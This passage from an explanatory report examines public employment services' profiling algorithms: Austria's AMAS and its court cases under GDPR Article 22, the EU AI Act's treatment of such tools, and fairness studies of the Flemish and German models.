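Women were much more likely than men to be placed in the group with the most support, and slightly more likely to be placed in the low group. According to the AMS, however, women were under-represented in the low group among everyone on the register, because the formula adds points for women in long spells of unemployment instead of deducting them. The plan would probably have moved support towards women and away from people over 50. The deduction for people over 50 was five times as large as the one for women, and the AMS acknowledged that they were over-represented in the low group, as were refugees. The charge that the system passed on the labour market's discrimination is much stronger for people over 50 than for women, although women got most of the attention.

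### Motivation, debts and the caseworker

AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debts, housing or a person's capacity to help themselves. The AMS left these to the caseworker, who was to treat the score as a "second opinion", discuss it with the unemployed person and correct it where necessary. If the person disagreed with the caseworker's assessment, the caseworker had to record this in the support agreement. In the tool's favour, the AMS had found that caseworkers' own estimates were more pessimistic than the software's.

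Allhutter and colleagues thought that the more pessimistic estimates might reflect caution. They doubted that caseworkers could do all that the AMS expected of them. AMAS was meant to speed up interviews, but caseworkers now had to explain the score and the factors behind it, and justify any change. They also could not tell which scores were wrong. The critics cited Poland, where caseworkers rarely changed a profile, although they had other ways to influence the result. The critics also found it odd that the AMS considered soft skills too hard to measure but reduced health to a yes or no.

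The AMS was sure that software and caseworker together would forecast better than caseworkers alone. It gave epicenter.works no figures for either.

### What the 80% covered

The agency published accuracy rates for the model's high and low groups. About 80% of the people in the high group reached 90 days of work, and about 85% of those in the low group failed to reach 180 days. Among 440,000 cases with complete records, 32% were in the high group and 4% in the low group at registration, so the two rates cover just over a third of the cases. The 20% of wrong predictions in the high group come to about 28,000 cases in which someone would have had the least support and not found lasting work in time.

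Allhutter and colleagues objected that these rates do not count people the model should have put in a group but did not. When epicenter.works asked for those errors, the AMS replied that the question made no sense for the medium group, because placement in that group is not a forecast. This is true by the agency's definition, but it also means the agency could raise its hit rates by moving more people into the medium group. It had set the cut-offs to reach the accuracy it reported.

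Among people with complete records, the share in the low group rose the longer they stayed registered, from 45% after one year to 65% after two. In Vienna, 29% of people with broken work records were in the low group on the first day, and almost none were in the high group.

### A test on young people in Vienna

Outsiders first tested the model on data about real people after the ban. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of people who had registered in Vienna in 2014, linked to their employment records. The study selected the 678 who were under 25, kept 30% for testing, and applied the weights for young adults that the AMS had released in 2020. Because under-25s could not be classed as low, the model only had to separate high from medium.

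The model was right for 67% of the young people in the sample. Rating nobody's chances as high would have been right about as often, because only about a third of the sample found lasting work within the seven months. Half of those the model rated high found such work, whereas the agency's own documentation had reported a hit rate of 73%. The model also missed 85% of those who did find work.

In this variant, the difference between the sexes was the opposite of the one the public had argued about. Being a woman added 0.20, and care duties subtracted 1.05. Young women in the sample found work 9 percentage points more often than young men, but the model put them in the high group 19 points more often. Among those who found no work, it also wrongly put women in the high group 19 points more often than men. A young woman who needed help was therefore more likely to be passed over than a young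 man in the same position.

Achterhold and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. Setting different cut-offs for men and women shrank the gap between them in the high group from 19 points to 2. Accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%, which they considered tolerable. But the share of correct predictions in the high group fell from 50% to 38%. Random selection would get a third right, so the fairer forecast is not very useful.

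The study tested only about 200 people, all young and from one city. It used having a child as a proxy for care duties and a survey question as a proxy for health. Its table of weights is also labelled as base-10 logarithms, but the formula needs natural ones. If the label is right, the scores were too close to the middle and too few people passed 66%. The label is probably a mistake, since vocational school would otherwise multiply the odds of finding work by more than twelve. The results cast doubt on AMAS for young adults, but they do not show how it performed for a 50-year-old with a complete record.

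### What publishing the formula did

Anyone with the 2018 paper could see how much the model subtracted for being a woman, and the agency had to defend the number in public. Nobody could have debated caseworkers' private judgements in this way. The paper gave critics their best evidence, but readers can also use it to check the critics' claim and find that the deduction often brought women more support.

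The model had 96 equations, one for each combination of two forecasts, four populations (people with complete records, young people, migrants and people with broken work records) and twelve points in time, from registration to the 48th month. The 2018 paper gave only one of them, and weights for young adults followed in 2020. The weight for women was negative in the 2018 equation but positive for young adults and in long spells of unemployment, so the most quoted number in the debate applied to only some of the people concerned. Even the 2018 equation simplified the procedure, which sorted people into cells by their characteristics. Allhutter and colleagues complained that Holl and colleagues explained the logistic conversion in detail but never defined "health impairment" or "care duties".

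When epicenter.works asked for the other weights in 2019, the AMS answered that documenting them would cost about €4,500. Developing the model had cost €237,000 before tax. Asked for the source code, the agency named the general-purpose programs the model ran on, such as the statistics package R, and noted that anyone could download them. This was true, but those programs do not show how the AMS scored people. The agency also said it knew of no recognised way to audit an algorithm. In a 2019 leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, the labour ministry (BMASGK) promised that an outside institute would observe the launch and report regularly.

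A project of the Austrian Academy of Sciences recommended going further than publishing the formula, with openness about both system and data, public consultation, and rights of access and objection for the people scored. The formula alone provides none of these. A woman of 52 can look up the 0.70 applied to her age group, but she cannot change her age or learn from the number why employers prefer someone younger.

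Kopf complained in 2025 that critics had prejudged the system, sometimes even though they knew better. He said the AMS had lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested and would not revive AMAS. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

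## Austria's court cases and European law on automated decisions

Austria's data protection authority set its ban on AMAS to start on 1 January 2021, the day the AMS planned to make the tool compulsory. The AMS could avoid the ban only by finding a suitable legal basis before then. Three court judgments followed over the next five years, and the outcome came to depend on how much caseworkers rely on a score they are free to change.

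### The ban and its first reversal

The authority acted under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Austrian law that supplements it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) later summarised the authority's two objections.

One objection was that no statute clearly allowed the AMS to calculate people's chances of finding work. The employment service statute described the agency's aims and tasks in general terms. The authority thought this was not enough because profiling creates new information about a person ("informational added value"), which a law would have to mention expressly.

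The other objection concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The authority accepted that AMS guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers. But it considered the guidelines an internal matter that did not bind the agency and that nobody outside it could enforce. It also could not rule out that some caseworkers would rely on the score alone.

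The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that the statute gave the agency a legal basis to process the relevant data for its tasks. The judges held that the score added no information, because anyone who assesses a person's prospects has to weigh the same facts, with or without software. They read Article 22 as covering only decisions made with no human involvement. They also held that the guidelines did bind AMS staff, who had to discuss the score with the unemployed person and then decide for themselves.

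The authority had argued that interviews would become shorter and that caseworkers would start copying the score. The court set this argument aside because it considered whether the AMS prevented misuse of the tool to be a separate question from whether the tool was lawful. This made the case easier to decide, but it left out how caseworkers would use the score in practice, which mattered most to the people being scored.

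### The SCHUFA test

The authority appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on a German case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives banks the result. A court in Wiesbaden had asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, even though the bank decided whether to grant the loan.

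The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank's action depends decisively on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in nearly all cases.

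The court was worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. The credit agency would not have to explain the score, since the bank had made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a decision can violate it even if nobody complains.

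The Supreme Administrative Court applied this test to AMAS two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The AMS won on the question of legal basis. The judges classed job counselling as a service, not an exercise of state power, so a stricter Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. The GDPR requires a statute to describe the public task clearly, but not to describe each kind of processing. The Austrian statute also listed the data the agency could use. Poland's employment statute had no such list, which is a large part of why its Constitutional Tribunal struck down the profiling rules.

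On Article 22, the court overturned the 2020 judgment. The fact that caseworkers made the final decision was not enough, because the banks also made the final decision in the SCHUFA case. Guidelines and training might show that caseworkers did not rely on AMAS alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else caseworkers considered or how much weight they gave it. The Supreme Administrative Court therefore sent the case back and told the lower court to hold an oral hearing.

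If the score was decisive, AMAS was unlawful unless a legal rule authorised automated decisions and included safeguards. The judges found no such rule in the employment service statute. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on health data, which AMAS used.

### Why the AMS won, and why it came too late

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban for the second time on 1 September 2025. According to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, the judges found that caseworkers always interviewed the person before choosing a category, and that they were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score if they judged the person's prospects differently. The software could not overwrite a category that a caseworker had changed.

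Caseworkers could also see an explanation of each classification, and every regional office had an "AMAS representative" who checked results that seemed implausible. Unemployed people could complain to an ombudsman. The AMS tracked changes to the scores so that it could step in if caseworkers were routinely accepting the scores. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation by NEGZ, a German centre for digital government, also lists systematic training against bias among the Austrian safeguards.

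The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own discretion. The court replied that nothing indicated AMS caseworkers would do so, given the guidelines and the checks on them. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because AMAS had only been through a test phase and nobody could know how caseworkers would treat the scores once every job centre had to use them in shorter interviews. The safeguards that PPC Land describes show that caseworkers could change a score, but not how often they did.

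The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions.

The victory had no practical use for the AMS. According to VOL.AT, the authority's decision covered storing and processing the data as well as using the tool, so the AMS deleted its work on AMAS in autumn 2020, shortly before its first court victory that December. Reviving AMAS would therefore mean rebuilding most of a €2.5 million system, and Kopf thought too much time had passed.

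### A caseworker who could override but rarely does

The SCHUFA judges did not specify a threshold at which a score becomes decisive. In their case, lenders refused credit nearly every time a score was bad, so a job centre where caseworkers almost never override the tool looks similar. But a low override rate can also mean that caseworkers reached the same view on their own.

The override rate alone does not show how much a score influences decisions. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 people and caseworkers override it for 40 of them, or 4%. If caseworkers who had not seen the score would have disagreed with it about 50 people, the score changed the category of only ten. If they would have disagreed about 300, it changed the category of 260.

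An agency can find out whether caseworkers are following the score or just agreeing with it by having some of them write down their own estimate before they see it. The AMS had made such a comparison and found that caseworkers were more pessimistic than the software. If they had then hardly ever changed a score, that would have suggested they were following it. A caseworker may, with good reason, defer to a score because it is usually more accurate. But the person still ends up in the category the software chose, and under the SCHUFA test that seems to be what counts.

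The effort needed to override a profile also matters. Polish caseworkers had to justify each override in writing and changed fewer than 4% of profiles, and the profile determined by law which programmes a person could use. A court applying the SCHUFA test here would probably have found an automated decision, although some caseworkers picked answers to get the profile they wanted, which would have complicated the argument. The Austrian design looks better on this point, since caseworkers could correct the score and had a duty to do so if it seemed wrong.

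The effect on the person must also be significant. PPC Land reports that people in the low AMAS group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training. Someone who had hoped to retrain for a skilled trade might reasonably consider this exclusion significant, though the label may have changed little for most others in the group.

### What an agency has to explain

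When Article 22 applies, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the company had used and how those data led to the result. Blasek (2025), in a presentation on credit scoring, notes that this does not include a duty to disclose the algorithm. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a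 trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

By this standard, the formula that the AMS had published would not have been an explanation, but a caseworker could have given one quite easily. In the earlier example, the 35-year-old shop assistant with care duties had a 65% chance. The caseworker could have told her that her chance would have been 68% without care duties, and that the threshold for the high group was 66%. An agency with a black-box model can produce the same kind of explanation by changing one fact in the record and running the model again.

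European law therefore doesn't oblige a job centre to use a model that people can read. However, an explanation of one result reveals less than a published rule. The shop assistant would learn how care duties affected her own score, but not that they had no effect on men's scores, which anyone could find out from the AMS's formula and its letters. Where a model uses hundreds of characteristics, as in Flanders, the agency also has to choose which differences to mention.

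In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) decided a case about a man who wanted a credit agency to explain his score. A lower court had sided with him because mail-order companies could use such a score to refuse payment by instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, holding that the right to an explanation depends on a concrete automated decision about the person and that the possibility of one is not enough.

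If caseworkers make the decision, as the 2025 ruling found for AMAS, there is no automated decision and so no right under Article 15 to learn how the score was produced. The AMS did tell caseworkers to discuss the score with jobseekers, but that duty came from its own guidelines. An agency could therefore use a score in every interview without having to explain the model's logic under Article 15, as long as the score was not decisive.

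### Job-centre tools in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on "high-risk" AI systems according to their purpose, and Annex III lists those purposes. The European Commission explains how it interprets the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Three entries could cover tools in job centres.

| Entry in Annex III | Subject | Job-centre tools that could fall under it |
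|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Access or assignment to education and vocational training | Tools that match jobseekers to courses or apprenticeships |
| 4(a) | Recruitment and selection | Tools that rank candidates for a vacancy or suggest vacancies to jobseekers |
| 5(a) | Eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and decisions to grant or withdraw them | Tools that assess or prioritise claims for unemployment support |

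Entry 5(a) is the best fit for a tool that only predicts long-term unemployment, though none of these entries names such a tool. The Commission counts "employment and training services" among the essential services. It also treats a tool as high-risk if it prioritises applications when resources are short and so affects when people get help. This description fits the colour labels in Flanders, which the agency uses to decide whom to support first. It would also fit AMAS, which would have kept one group out of expensive training.

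However, the Commission does not count tools as high-risk if they only identify people who need preventive health care and nobody uses the result to prioritise or exclude them. By the same reasoning, a job centre could use risk scores to plan its budget without the tool counting as high-risk. But agencies score individuals mostly to decide whom to help first, so this would exempt few profiling tools.

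Entry 5(a) applies only to tools used by public authorities or on their behalf. The Austrian judges' view that counselling is not an exercise of state power would probably not have exempted the AMS, because the Commission's definition of a public authority, taken from European case law, includes public-law bodies that the state set up and that only the state can dissolve.

#### No exemption for a second opinion

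The Act exempts tools on the list that do only minor work, meaning that they perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A job centre might argue that a risk score is preparatory because the real assessment happens in the interview. The AMS's description of its score as a "second opinion" would support this argument.

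The argument fails because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, economic situation or health. Estimating a person's chance of finding work is a clear example, and the Supreme Administrative Court had no doubt that AMAS was profiling. Even without this rule, the Commission would not regard a tool as preparatory if it produced a specific evaluation or recommendation for the individual case.

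In the Commission's reading, a provider cannot make a system low-risk by adding a person who has to approve the result either. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a caseworker's part in the decision can take a tool outside the rule, and the AMS won on that ground. The same tool with the same safeguards could therefore fall outside Article 22 and still be high-risk under the AI Act.

According to the Commission, simply grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from the grouping. The old Flemish rule, which gave under-25s priority, would probably not count as profiling.

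### Whether a regression is AI

This matters only if the tool is an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The definition covers a random forest that a computer has built from old records, but the Act's preamble excludes systems that carry out rules written solely by people.

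Poland's scoring formula would almost certainly not count as an AI system either, since people had set the points. In a footnote about websites that tell voters which party suits them, the Commission gives static questionnaires with fixed scoring as an example of a system that is not AI.

Logistic regression is harder to classify, because a computer derives the weights from past records but the finished tool only adds them up. The Commission's separate guidelines of February 2025 on the definition of an AI system list linear and logistic regression among the established methods that do not go beyond basic data processing. That passage is about systems that speed up mathematical optimisation, and it isn't clear whether it covers a regression that sorts unemployed people. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a tool like AMAS may or may not count as an AI system.

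If the Act does not cover regression, agencies have a reason to prefer simple models, because a published regression would be exempt from its duties and a random forest would not. That might be welcome, since people can check such models. But the Act would also fail to protect people from a simple model that is inaccurate or unfair, and AMAS did poorly when researchers tested its formula on young people in Vienna. Article 22, by contrast, covers automated decisions of any kind, including those that follow a hand-written formula. Kopf has said that one would now use AI instead of regression, so a successor to AMAS would very likely have to comply with both laws.

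### What agencies will owe, and when

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds its own tool is both. As a provider, it must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, test its accuracy, and design it so that people can supervise it. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits and disregard or reverse its output. The Act specifically mentions the danger of relying too readily on the output.

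As a deployer, the agency must assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system works, and tell unemployed people that it is using a high-risk system on them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The assessment must cover who is affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will supervise the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. It would be the natural place to compare a profiling tool's false positive rates between groups, though the Act does not prescribe a particular measure.

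Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if the system was not decisive, so it fills part of the gap that the Austrian judgments left. For example, if a caseworker looked at a risk score and then refused someone a training place, that person could ask what part the score had played, even if the caseworker had considered the case carefully. The right applies only if the tool counts as AI.

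None of these duties applies to job centres yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The duties for the systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also broadened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help agencies check their tools for unequal errors.

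Older tools may have longer to comply, because the 2024 Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already used into line, unless they changed the design significantly before then. The Commission's reading of Annex III could still change. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until July. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

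## Flanders and Germany: errors across groups and who gains from help

The Flemish employment agency, VDAB, was using a profiling tool while Austria's courts argued over one that never left its test phase. Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven, two researchers at KU Leuven, obtained the scores from VDAB's machine-learning model and compared them with records of who later found work. This let them measure how the errors of a model in use differed across groups.

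### Whom to contact first

VDAB's model estimates a new jobseeker's chance of finding, within six months, work that lasts at least 28 days. According to *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence* (Struyven, 2020), it uses past unemployment, work experience, age, languages, studies, and preferred jobs and regions. It also uses activity on MijnLoopbaan ("my career"), the agency's online platform, such as updating a CV or a list of preferred jobs.

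The agency can collect data on online activity at almost no cost and update a score whenever that activity changes. But someone who looks for work through friends or former colleagues leaves few traces on a website. Eticas Foundation's *Flemish AI public employment service*, a short register entry, records criticism that the tracking threatens privacy and could deepen existing inequalities. To make decisions fairer, VDAB also introduced a separate dashboard that shows people's efforts to find work (Zwaenepoel and Zanoni, 2025).

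According to Zezulka and Genin's *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), VDAB used the score only to help caseworkers and their managers decide whom to contact first. If the score wrongly flags someone, the agency therefore makes an early contact that the person did not need, and if it misses someone who needs help, that help comes later.

Even that role may be smaller than it sounds. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared three routes into counselling in Flanders: the algorithm, the jobseeker's own request and the caseworker's choice. The algorithm accounted for only a small fraction of the people in the study. Caseworkers also seemed to know things about people's prospects that the score missed. This is consistent with the Fribourg pilot, in which caseworkers forecast worse than a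 model, because caseworkers can still know a few relevant facts that aren't in the records.

VDAB has also used the model to estimate the job prospects of everyone on its register. Belga News Agency reports in *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance* that 18% of 213,429 registered jobseekers had more than a 50% chance of finding work within six months. In Desiere and Struyven's data, about half of those who had just registered found work in that time. Prospects are much worse across the whole register because people who find work leave it and the others accumulate.

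### What the ratio of 2.6 measures

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, applied the January 2018 version of the model to all 288,765 people who registered with VDAB during 2016. They classed the 33.8% of jobseekers with an estimated chance below 45% as high risk. They compared the model with a lottery and with a rule that flagged everyone with low education, each of which also flagged 33.8%. Overall the model was right more often, as the first section reported. The table splits the results by origin.

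| | Lottery | Low-education rule | VDAB's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of the false positive rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

Desiere and Struyven measure discrimination by the ratio in the last row. Among people who went on to find work, the model wrongly flagged those of foreign origin 2.6 times as often as those of Belgian origin. The more accurate method has the worse ratio, which they describe as a trade-off between accuracy and equity.

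Both groups' false positive rates are lower with the model than with the education rule. Of 100 people of foreign origin who would soon have found work, the rule wrongly flags 43 and the model 39. The ratio between the two groups' rates is worse only because the rate fell proportionally much more for people of Belgian origin, from 23 to 15 per 100.

The same figures can also be used to calculate what proportion of future long-term unemployed people each method finds. If a share p of a group stays unemployed, a lottery that flags 33.8% of people is right in 0.338p + 0.662(1 − p) of cases. The lottery's accuracy was 51.5% for people of Belgian origin and 45.8% for people of foreign origin, which implies that about 45% of the first group and 63% of the second were still without lasting work after six months. Combining these shares with the accuracy and false positive rates in the table gives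 the proportion for each method.

| Share of the future long-term unemployed whom the method flags | Low-education rule | VDAB's model |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian origin | about 38% | about 42% |
| Foreign origin | about 48% | about 69% |

If a flag brings an earlier offer of help, people of foreign origin do better under the model, because it flags fewer of those who do not need help and many more of those who do. It serves people of Belgian origin who will stay unemployed worst, since it misses more than half of them. If a flag brought stricter checks instead, the 39% would be the main concern. Struyven also distinguishes between supporting and monitoring jobseekers, and the ratio of 2.6 is much more relevant to monitoring than to the way VDAB used its score.

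In slides, Struyven defends the measure as independent of existing inequalities in the data. This claim has some basis, because the measure looks only at people who found work, so a group does not count as wronged merely because more of its members stay unemployed. But a higher rate of long unemployment in a group still tends to raise its false positive rate, as the example of two groups in the first section showed.

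The cut-off also affects accuracy and the ratio. The model is most accurate with a cut-off of 45%. With a lower cut-off, it flags few people, most of them of foreign origin, so the ratio rises while accuracy falls. VDAB's red label starts below 35%, so the ratio for the people the agency put first was probably above 2.6. With a higher cut-off, the ratio falls, but the agency has to contact more people. Flagging everybody would give a perfect ratio of 1 but set no priorities. Desiere and Struyven built a graph that shows officials the model's accuracy and discrimination at every cut-off. Struyven concludes that, with a suitable cut-off, the model could be more accurate than the education rule without discriminating more, or equally accurate while discriminating less.

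The education rule is very short, and anyone can check whether VDAB has applied it properly. But the agency gives up eight points of accuracy by using it, and the rule wrongly flags more people in both groups. A readable rule with two or three questions might lose less accuracy.

### Leaving origin out of the model

VDAB's model produced the ratio of 2.6 without using origin, nationality or gender. Two people who differ only in these attributes get the same score, but the model can still use language skills, which are closely correlated with origin. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reviews the Flemish results and adds that the model also wrongly flags older and disabled people more often.

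Removing language skills too would probably narrow the gap, but it would hide a real obstacle to work that an agency can address with a language course. An agency also needs to know people's origin to find such a gap. Desiere and Struyven could calculate their ratio only because they had each person's origin on record, separately from the model.

### A simulation on German records

Germany had no such tool. Its caseworkers judge people's prospects themselves, and until 2017 they placed each person in one of six profiles according to how long they expected the search for work to take. To find out what a statistical model would do with the records the German agency already keeps, Kern and colleagues took a 2% random sample of the country's administrative employment records and selected the 303,724 people who had been unemployed at some point between 2010 and 2016. These people had 643,690 spells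 of unemployment, of which 15.2% lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

From the records they built 157 characteristics covering age, education, region, employment history and the last job. They left out gender and nationality. They fitted four kinds of model to a random 20,000 spells from each year from 2010 to 2015, and tested them on all 89,710 spells that began in 2016:

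- a plain logistic regression
- a penalised logistic regression, which shrinks the weights of characteristics that add little
- a random forest
- gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that the earlier trees left

The table shows how each model did when it flagged the riskiest 10% of spells (8,971 spells). The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen long spell got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen shorter one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

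| | Ranking score | Flags that were right | Long spells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.700 | 32.8% | 25.6% |
| Penalised regression | 0.760 | 35.1% | 27.4% |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 36.5% | 28.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.770 | 37.4% | 29.2% |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from refining the regression, which is still a list of weights that an agency could publish. Replacing it with gradient boosting adds 0.01 to the ranking measure. The gap is a little wider in the number of people correctly flagged, at about 3,350 for gradient boosting and 3,150 for the regression, compared with about 1,150 for random selection. A regression with 157 characteristics is not a short rule, but this comparison gives an agency little reason to choose a black-box model over it.

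All the models missed many long spells. Gradient boosting missed 71% of them at this cut-off. Flagging the riskiest 25% raised the share it found to 57.6%, but only 29.6% of the flags were then correct. Its overall accuracy at the stricter cut-off was 84.7%, below the 87.2% an agency would get by flagging nobody. Training on 2015 alone made the models only slightly worse, so an agency could refit its model every year to keep up with the labour market.

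Kern and colleagues then looked at whom each model would select under three policies: the riskiest 10%, the riskiest 25%, and the middle half, which imitates the Austrian plan. They measured the share selected in one group minus the share selected in the other, so +3 for women means the policy selects women 3 percentage points more often than men.

| | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
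|---|---|---|
| Actually unemployed for over a year | +1 | −2 |
| Riskiest 10%, plain regression | +2 | −7 |
| Riskiest 10%, gradient boosting | +3 | −6 |
| Riskiest 25%, plain regression | +3 | +1 |
| Riskiest 25%, penalised regression | +6 | −9 |
| Riskiest 25%, random forest | +6 | −13 |
| Riskiest 25%, gradient boosting | +7 | −12 |
| Middle half, plain regression | 0 | +20 |
| Middle half, gradient boosting | −3 | +23 |

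The models mostly exaggerated small real differences between groups, even though their inputs included neither gender nor nationality. For non-Germans, the choice of policy mattered far more than the choice of model. With gradient boosting, an agency that helps the riskiest quarter would select non-Germans 12 percentage points less often than Germans, while one that helps the middle half, using the same scores, would select them 23 points more often. The choice of model also mattered under the policy of helping the riskiest quarter. Plain regression selected non-Germans about as often as Germans, and the random forest selected them 13 points less often.

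Part of the difference reflects education. Among people with an upper secondary diploma, the models selected men and women at nearly the same rate, and the gaps by nationality mostly shrank. But with gradient boosting, the policy for the middle half still selected non-Germans with a diploma 19 points more often than Germans with one.

The German pattern is the reverse of the Flemish one, where the model flagged people of foreign origin more often. The two studies define their groups differently. A German citizen with foreign parents counts as German in the German study but might count as foreign in the Flemish one. The Flemish model also predicts finding work, while a spell of unemployment in the German data ends when a person leaves the register, whether for a job or not. If non-Germans more often stop registering without having found work, the German records would make them look less at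 risk than they are.

Similar people were also treated less alike when the middle group was targeted. Kern and colleagues compared each person's result with those of the five people whose records were most similar, on a scale where 1 means the results always matched. Gradient boosting scored 0.93 when it selected the riskiest 10% and 0.77 when it selected the middle half. One reason may be that the middle group has both an upper and a lower cutoff, so a small difference in score can exclude someone at either end.

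The agency could knowingly accept a model that flags more women for help, because the German Social Code requires it to improve women's chances in the labour market. Kern and colleagues measured only who would be selected, not the false positive rates, so their results cannot be compared with the Flemish ratio. They also had no data on caseworkers' judgements in Germany, so they could not show whether a model would be fairer than existing practice.

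### A fair forecast and a widening gap

Desiere and Struyven tested a model for fairness against old records, and so did Kern and colleagues. Zezulka and Genin argue that such tests cannot show whether using the tool will make inequality worse. A prediction in a job centre is performative, meaning that it changes what it predicts. The agency acts on the score, the action changes who finds work, and the pattern in the old records no longer holds.

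One common test checks whether a score means the same in every group, so that 60% of women and 60% of men with a score of 60% stay unemployed. Another checks whether error rates are equal across groups among people with the same outcome, as Desiere and Struyven's ratio does. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model which passes either test when it is trained is virtually certain to fail it once an agency uses it. This happens even if nothing goes wrong, because the agency uses the score to change its decisions.

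An invented example shows how the gap can grow. An agency scores 200 women and 200 men, and the scoring is fair in the sense that a given score means the same for both groups. The agency then coaches everyone with a high score, but this helps the women less, perhaps because many of them need childcare more than interview practice.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 100 | 80 |
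| People with a 20% risk | 100 | 120 |
| Long-term unemployed without coaching | 80 | 72 |
| Risk in the high-score group after coaching | 55% | 40% |
| Long-term unemployed with coaching | 75 | 56 |

Coaching helps both women and men, and women get more of the places. But the gap between the two groups still grows from 8 people to 19, and a score of 60% now corresponds to a risk of 55% for women and 40% for men. The test on the old records would not have revealed these changes.

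Zezulka and Genin point out that some definitions of fairness can still be met after the change. An agency can keep giving similar people similar scores, or select the same share of each group, a measure the German study used. But neither requirement concerns the gap in unemployment itself, and selecting equal shares reduces accuracy.

Zezulka and Genin propose that an agency predict the gap before it introduces a tool. The agency first chooses the inequality it cares about, such as the difference between men's and women's chances of finding work. It then uses its existing records and the planned rule to estimate what that difference would be under the rule. In the example, it would need to know how much coaching has helped women and men with similar records, and whom the new rule would send to coaching. They illustrate the method with a simple model rather than a real agency's data. The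 method works only if the old records include enough comparable people who did and did not take part in the programme, which is also why programme effects are hard to estimate anywhere.

Their most dramatic example is the Austrian formula's deduction for women with care duties. They worry that an agency which withholds support from people with poor prospects would punish these women twice, although the Austrian deduction more often brought women extra support. They also object more generally that nobody had shown that a forecast of unemployment reliably predicts what a programme will achieve, and this objection to the Austrian plan is harder to answer.

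### Whether the people at highest risk gain most

The Flemish practice of contacting high-risk people first makes the opposite assumption from the Austrian one, which also needs evidence. According to the evaluations that Zezulka and Genin cite, effects differ widely between programmes and between people. In Switzerland, Belgium and Germany, agencies assigned people to programmes about as well as random assignment would have. Agencies could therefore do better by choosing the right people, if they can identify them.

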